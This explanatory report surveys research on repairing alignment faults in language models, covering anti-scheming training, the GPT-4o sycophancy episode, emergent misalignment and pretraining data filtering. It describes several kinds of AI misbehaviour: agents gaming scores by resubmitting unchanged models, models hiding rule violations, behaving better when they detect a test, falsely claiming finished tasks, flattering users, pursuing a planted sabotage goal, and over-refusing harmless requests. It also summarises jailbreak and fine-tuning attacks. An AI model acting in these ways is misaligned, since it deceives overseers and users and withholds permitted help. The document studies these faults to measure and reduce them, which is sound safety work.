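Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the broadest of these tests of targeted repair, first published in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and invented facts. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

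The score on each test is the share of the remaining gap that a repair closes:

share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A rise from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps they closed. Neglecting one test lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. With shares of 80%, 80% and 10%, the geometric mean is 40% and the ordinary average is 57%.

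Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The repairs mostly held up in conversations with an AI investigator, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Repairs developed on one test alone did not generalise, which is a good reason to collect failures from several sources. Instruction-following scores fell slightly or moderately in all ten cases.

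The comparison with human researchers is less informative than it looks. The 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each, but couldn't test and revise them. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human proposals averaged 20%, but the 85% comes from the best of many attempts in each run. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%. That proposal and the agents' best method shared the core idea of training the model to give its own honest answers even under pressure.

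The agents sometimes exploited random variation in the tests. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. A developer who retests a repair until it passes makes the same mistake.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. About 2,400 training examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. These figures may overstate the agent's success, because it had optimised for the same type of audit that produced them. They also cover only the ten chosen faults, and the study didn't check whether the repairs last through extensive later training.

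### Training against hidden misbehaviour

A repair is harder to judge if the model can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describe a joint experiment on this problem. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for example by hiding that it broke a rule.

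Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of written rules before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and require the model to report violations and to refuse any task it can't do without breaking the rules. Training used a narrow range of situations, while the 26 tests covered many others, in more than 180 settings in total.

| Measure | Model | Before training | After training |
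|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The rate fell about thirtyfold. In some of the remaining cases the model never considered the rules, and in others it did but broke them anyway. Very rarely, it invented a new principle or badly misrepresented an existing one. As with models A and B, the averages don't show whether these failures are random. If 180 settings counted equally, an average of 0.4% could come from a single setting that fails 72% of the time.

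After training, the models also remarked more often that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited such remarks out of a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

After training, 4.5% of o3's samples mentioned a test. Even if all of these would otherwise have contained a covert action, such remarks could explain only about 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which the rate of covert actions fell. For o4-mini, they could explain at most about 5.5 of 8.4 points. But a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and nobody knows how often that happens.

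The improvement was smaller on conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The model's typical deception there was falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the thirtyfold fall. It doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but one possible reason is the model's awareness of being tested.

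The researchers also gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the same training. This largely suppressed the goal, but after further searching they still found prompts on which the model broke the rules to pursue it. Separately, they tested the ordinary o4-mini and found that additional training on skills such as coding raised its rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. That is still far below the original 8.7%, but the increase means that a developer has to retest the model after every later round of training.

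## What can fine-tuning break elsewhere?

A language model has no separate set of weights for each prompt. Changing the weights to repair one answer therefore changes the probabilities of other answers too. For one small training step on an example A, the effect on another prompt B is roughly

change in loss on B ≈ −η (**g**_A · **g**_B)

where η is the size of the step and each **g** is a *gradient*, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With only two weights, **g**_A = (2, 1), **g**_B = (1, −3) and a step of 0.01, the loss on A falls by 0.05 and the loss on B rises by 0.01. If the gradients were similar, both losses would fall. That overlap is why a repair can work on prompts the developer never collected, and also why it can damage prompts the developer never thought about.

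Training also changes a model's general traits. When a model is trained on a hundred refusals, it can learn to recognise those requests or become more cautious about everything, and either change reduces the loss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

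In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

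Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If a developer adds one new signal with a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer still scores 0.075 higher overall. If the developer adds both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report retraining the model without particular changes, a test that would have shown how much each contributed.

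The update had passed its launch tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The model generally scored well on the company's own test sets, including those for behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, a decision it later called wrong.

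The fault may well have looked like an improvement in the user trial, since people who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up. An average also gives little weight to the conversations where flattery is most dangerous. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a risky personal decision, and the share of good answers in them falls from 95% to 50%. If the share in all other conversations rises from 90% to 91%, the overall score still rises from 90.1% to 90.6%. A better test would send the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and compare the two assessments.

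OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates.

### How a narrow fault spreads

The GPT-4o update changed how the model answered everyone, so its broad effects are perhaps not surprising. More surprisingly, fine-tuning a model on one narrow fault can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with programming.

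The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither had the same effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), so neither training on code nor the flaws in the code seemed to be enough to cause it.

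Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each question. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every field, and training it on the correct ones did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

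To find out why, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature that grew stronger after the bad training was most active on pretraining text quoting morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that strengthening a malicious or sarcastic one lowers the training loss by making bad car advice more likely, but also makes the character's other behaviours more likely.

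According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, bad training also weakens other features, and reactivating some of them can realign the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same combination in four open models, where features for deception and manipulation grew stronger and those for safety and the assistant's identity grew weaker.

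### An effect that doesn't always appear

Later studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two random seeds each. They had every model complete 240 neutral sentences three times and compared the two versions. Only two models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, were clearly worse after insecure code with both seeds. Three others, including Llama 3.1 70B, were clearly worse with only one, so whether emergent misalignment appears can depend on chance in training.

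Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more susceptible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size when they trained eight open models on 13 sets of mostly bad answers. The most affected model had 14 billion parameters. Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 of the models they trained became misaligned, though their test also included questions about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training.

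The damage also varies from question to question within the same model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's activations on questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and could partly predict from them which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

### Does a little good data reverse it?

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After about 120 examples, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. In a broader test, though, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

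In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then looked aligned on the usual questions. But when the prompt contained a coding cue, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, they could still give misaligned answers, even after all 10,000 examples.

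Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. With 20% insecure code in the training set, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt included the coding cue. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish.

| Question | Misaligned answers | Same question with a sea theme | Misaligned answers |
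|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | In the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | For a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

These failures depend on the topic but vary randomly from run to run. Even a tester who thought of the fishing question and asked it five times would have a 63% chance of seeing no misaligned answer. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the educational version of the insecure code, one of the controls that had seemed harmless. GPT-4.1 trained on it was significantly misaligned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

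Some of the apparent speed of recovery may come from irrelevant features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. This result comes from one model, whereas *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports low rates of misalignment in three models after most kinds of corrective training. Good data clearly helps, but good results on the usual questions don't show that the fault has gone, especially for prompts that resemble the bad training examples.

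### Refusing too much and forgetting

Fine-tuning on good data can also have side effects. If every new training example is a refusal, a model can do well in training by refusing anything that looks suspicious. For example, output-based consistency training cut successful jailbreaks of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 65 percentage points, but also cut answers to suspicious-looking harmless requests by 25 points.

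Which of those matters more depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a million requests include 100 disguised attacks and 10,000 harmless requests that look suspicious. The training would stop about 65 attacks and cause about 2,500 extra refusals. That could be worthwhile if the attackers want help with weapons, but may not be if they want copyrighted song lyrics.

Fine-tuning can cause *forgetting*, where a model gets worse at old skills. The fine-tuning loss covers only the new examples, so it doesn't rise when this happens. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on ordinary human-written data. This may be because human answers differ from the model's own style. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

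Domingues and colleagues measured several of these effects together. Their capability score averages results on tests of science, school maths and instruction-following. The misalignment column gives the average shift over eight behaviours, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The other columns show changes in percentage points, and all figures are averages over the 13 training sets.

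| Model | Misalignment | Capability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
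| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Qwen3 8B gave far fewer coherent answers, but its capability score rose slightly, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed the damage. Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed, possibly because the training method modified only some parts of its unusual architecture.

The researchers chose most of this training data because it causes misalignment, so a careful repair should do less harm. The refusal column combines justified and unjustified refusals, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

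### Comparing the new version with the old one

The most direct check for side effects is to run the old and new versions on the same prompts and list every prompt whose result changed. Suppose a repair gives these results on 10,000 prompts:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,600 | 100 |
| Old version fails | 200 | 100 |

The average failure rate drops from 3% to 2%, but 100 prompts that used to work now fail. If most of those prompts are about drug interactions, a medical service shouldn't release the new version.

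Random failures complicate this comparison. If model A failed 1% of the time on every prompt and ran twice on 10,000 prompts, about 99 would pass the first time and fail the second, even though the model had not changed. Running each of those 99 prompts ten more times would distinguish most chance failures from real ones. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has only a 0.4% chance of failing twice or more in ten runs, while a broken one will fail nearly every time. Smaller changes are harder to detect. A prompt whose failure rate has risen from 1% to 10% will fail at most once in ten runs about three-quarters of the time, so important prompts need many more runs. Some of the 200 repaired prompts may also have passed by luck, so they need the same check.

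Prompts also have to cover topics outside the repair. Domingues and colleagues excluded test questions from the same field as the training data and drew ten answers at temperature 1 for each open-ended prompt. They scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, because the usual eight questions give a good idea of the overall size of a change but not of which behaviours changed. Each behaviour's shift is the rise in its share of misaligned answers, divided by the largest possible rise. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, although their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18.

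Dividing in this way can make a change look larger than it is when the original rate is high. For example, Gemma 4 31B had a deception shift of 0.425, which would be a rise of 17 percentage points if 60% of its answers were deceptive before training. Developers should therefore report the raw rates as well.

The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest also testing the model on unrelated questions that share some surface feature with the training data. For example, if a model was fine-tuned to be less sycophantic using conversations that contain "Are you sure?", a tester could put the same phrase into conversations about cooking or tax. If the model learned to stand by its answer whenever that phrase appears, it may now defend real mistakes.

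A control model helps identify the cause of damage. Domingues and colleagues trained most of their controls on the same prompts with good answers, and those controls showed almost no misalignment. A developer testing a repair could fine-tune the old version on an equal amount of unrelated data. Damage in both models probably comes from fine-tuning in general, while damage in only the repaired model comes from the repair.

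Testing copies of a model saved during training can show when to stop. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task after eight of 40 steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven cases where misalignment occurred. It never achieved both when the model was trained on reckless medical advice. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide these copies, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

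A model's activations may show a problem before its answers do. Wang and colleagues found that the feature for morally questionable characters became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. This check requires access to the model's activations. It also requires a feature already linked to the fault, so it would be less useful for detecting side effects that nobody expects.

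## Does removing harmful training data make a model more reliable?

Removing harmful training data can keep a model from learning dangerous facts. It does much less to prevent bad conduct, such as abusive language or willingness to help with a harmful request, and it sometimes makes such conduct harder to correct. Where facts are the problem, the gain in reliability can be large. Suppose a fine-tuned model explains how to alter a virus on 1% of runs and refuses on the rest. Someone who keeps asking will get the explanation after 100 tries on average. A model that never learned the facts can't reveal them on any run, however the request is worded.

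### From a definition of harm to a new model

Cleaning a pretraining corpus usually takes five steps:

1. Define what counts as harmful, with a written policy, a list of terms or a set of labelled examples.
2. Run a cheap check, such as a word search, on every document.
3. Run a more accurate and more expensive classifier on the documents that the cheap check flagged.
4. Remove the documents that fail, or have a language model rewrite them.
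5. Train a new model from the start on the result.

The two checks form a cascade like those used on live traffic, but mistakes have different consequences. A false positive deletes one harmless document, often one of thousands on its subject, so developers can set a low threshold. A missed document is harder to correct than a miss in live traffic, because developers have to train the model again to undo what it learned, whereas they can update a live filter without changing the model.

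The last step is expensive, so developers have looked for ways around it. *Unlearning* methods fine-tune a finished model to remove particular knowledge, but they mostly hide it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of filtering so far, that further fine-tuning can consistently undo existing unlearning methods within several hundred steps.

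### What the Deep Ignorance models didn't know

The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with text on dangerous biology and some without. Training used 550 billion tokens per model, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more instructional and specialist text. The researchers were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, and which developers can't guard with a live filter.

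EleutherAI's team defined the unwanted knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and biological weapons, which serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a language model to extract a list of blocked terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. According to their blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, the list had about 6,000 terms and the training corpus had over 400 million documents. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage passed the search for these terms. Documents with two or more of the terms could go on to a small classifier, which the team had trained on about 198,000 examples.

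The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the final one. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it removed only the blocklisted documents that the classifier also rejected (5.0%). The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

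A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right and guessing gets 25%. So the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on these questions, though *circuit breaking*, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, lowered scores further. The team also ran a separate test of 1,076 questions, comparing the probabilities a model gave to each answer without showing it the options together, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

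The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to learning the missing material later. When the researchers fine-tuned models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in up to 10,000 steps, the filtered models were the most resistant in every comparison but one. They resisted more than ten times as long as models protected only by fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged. This durability matters to a developer who plans to keep training a model, because the repairs described in earlier sections need retesting after each round.

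O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 could run more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would probably require scarcer expertise.

Filtering failed to protect against information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A search tool could supply such text automatically. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied text, and combining it with filtering worked best across the attacks. But nothing the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness is less serious if the attacker has to find the document first, since they could then read it themselves.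 The ability to use supplied text may even help a company that wants to give vetted scientists access to a database without teaching its contents to the public model.

The team also added false biology to the training text, hoping that a model trained on it would be harder to retrain with accurate information than one that merely lacked that information. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biology to use clues in the questions.

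None of these models had been fine-tuned to act as an assistant, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. The results are therefore good evidence about missing facts, but little evidence of how a filtered assistant would handle a harmful request.

### How precise can the cut be?

A similar experiment at Anthropic had a weaker effect. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained a medium-sized model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports.

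The change is easier to picture as a share of questions the model knows. If it knows a share *k* and guesses the rest among four options, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

By this formula, the model's knowledge covered 11.6% of the answers before filtering and 7.7% after. Filtering therefore left two-thirds of what little dangerous knowledge the model had. It did not significantly harm the model's general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology. A lower threshold would have removed more dangerous knowledge, but also more harmless knowledge.

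A filter that scores well on a test may still fail in training, so the only sure way to test one is to train a model on the data it lets through. In the same experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared six ways of classifying documents by their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct (*P*) and the share of harmful documents caught (*R*) as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after the small classifier. Models trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about weapons than models trained without any filter. They suggest that the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages.

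Whole documents are also a crude unit. An article on growing vegetables indoors may mention *E. coli* once, and a document filter has to keep or delete all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. In the simpler version of their method, the model reads every token but the training loss skips the medical ones:

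loss = −Σ *m*ₜ log P(token *t* | earlier tokens)

where *m*ₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Token filtering also preserved more biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge, although it slightly lowered the largest models' scores on biology questions.

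Labelling tokens takes more work than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford labelled a small sample using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into readable features. They then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token. Even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing a token compensated for a poor classifier, but the model also lost some harmless knowledge. The researchers also warn that much larger models may learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the trend they found.

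A model that lacks the facts may still answer. When asked common medical questions, the filtered models made false claims, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Filtering therefore replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and a developer still has to teach the model to decline.

### Why clean text doesn't make a polite model

Developers also filter out abusive text, but the evidence on this suggests the opposite conclusion. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with a billion parameters on clean web text and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Then they tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

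The table gives the average toxicity of the models' answers to one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means pushing the model's activations away from toxicity as it writes.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% of text from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
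| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every correction. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose again at higher shares. Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's, so the last row overstates the 4chan model's advantage. Weak steering reduced this ability by about the same amount in both models.

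The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and has more concepts than it has room for separate directions. Li, Chen and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of *i* = largest |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each **v** is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that a concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a tiny artificial model, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, medical descriptions of the body, steering away from one also disrupts the other. More examples of abuse would give toxicity a clearer direction, which is easier to suppress. The researchers found that toxicity was indeed easier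 to detect in the activations of the 4chan models.

The benefit for harmful requests is less certain. With strong steering, an automated jailbreak succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the model whose training data included 10% 4chan text, a difference that could be due to chance. Without steering, the jailbreak succeeded on at least 80% of prompts for both models.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with training only on safe text. They scored web documents from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. After fine-tuning on refusals, almost no attacks succeeded against either the standard model or the final version. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths, which is unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

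| Pretraining text | Attacks that succeed after fine-tuning on maths |
|---|---|
| All of it | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

The rewritten documents kept the facts but changed the setting. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The warning tag was a special token that the researchers scattered through unsafe text. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure drops the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. When the researchers added the tags only in fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks still succeeded.

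These gains may not extend to other attacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The filtered models also failed to resist prompts containing several examples of harmful answers. Still, adding good examples seems more promising for conduct than deleting bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also improved models' conduct by adding synthetic text to the corpus. This had only a marginal effect on general ability, and there was no obvious need to filter the rest of the corpus for alignment.

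### Missing knowledge and learned conduct

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for virology but not for abuse because precise facts come from a small share of documents, and a model trained without those documents doesn't learn the facts. A model needs no particular fact to be rude or willing to help with a crime. It can pick up either trait from many ordinary texts, and it may need to have seen bad conduct to recognise and avoid it.

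The proposal fits the results so far but is still a hypothesis, because the experiments behind it used different models, corpora and attacks. To test it directly, researchers could remove facts from one copy of a corpus and abuse from another, train a model on each, and then apply the same fine-tuning and attacks to both.

A model can sometimes learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject was filtered out of its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

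The researchers think their models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That ability is enough for a ban on a whole subject, but it wouldn't help a model tell an insult from a quotation of one, because every word would be familiar. The filtered models were also poor at separating neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble permitting one and forbidding the other.

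### Harm that a model works out for itself

Even perfect filtering may leave facts that a model can combine. If a corpus says that drug B causes heart failure, a model may be able to answer someone who asks what would cause heart failure, even though no document gave that advice. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an artificial world of invented drug effects, where describing a drug's dangerous effect counts as harmless but naming a drug that would produce a dangerous effect counts as harmful.

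The researchers trained small models on different versions of the corpus and taught them all to refuse harmful requests. They then attacked the models in two ways, by supplying the opening of the answer and by fine-tuning the model on harmless data before making the harmful request.

| Treatment of the corpus | Attacks that succeed, supplied opening | Attacks that succeed, after harmless fine-tuning |
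|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful text | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful text as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a dangerous effect | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Remove harmful text and add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every mention of danger from the training data worked, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, and a model trained without any text about side effects can't warn anyone about them.

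*Safety reflections* are short labels inserted throughout the training text. The researchers cut each document into pieces of up to about 100 words and used a small filter, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, to classify each piece. They inserted a label with the word "Safe" after each harmless piece, and "Unsafe", the type of harm and a marker that ends the text after each harmful one. The model learns to write these labels as it generates text and to stop after an "Unsafe" label. In the artificial world, this kept accuracy on harmless questions at 75.0%.

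The team then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with reflections on 100 billion tokens of real web text. They compared it with a model trained without reflections and the published model from *Safety Pretraining*. All three refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but the model with reflections best resisted attacks that supplied the opening of its answer or used optimised prompts. It also resisted fine-tuning attacks better than the model without reflections. Its own fine-tuning data contained reflections too, so the gain comes from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

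The method in effect trains a model to act as its own output filter. The model could therefore miss whatever Qwen3Guard misses, since Qwen3Guard supplied every label. Like a live filter, the method can also catch random failures, because the model has another chance to detect a bad answer every hundred words or so.

### Would a second round of cleaning help?

A model trained on cleaner text might be a better judge of text. Robin Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes using it to filter the corpus again, training another model on what remains, and repeating. If each round removes a share *p* of the harmful documents still present, the share left after *n* rounds is

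(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 80%, 20% of the harmful documents remain after one round and 4% after two. The process must eventually stop, because it only removes documents and the corpus is finite. It stops when the latest model classifies none of its own training documents as harmful.

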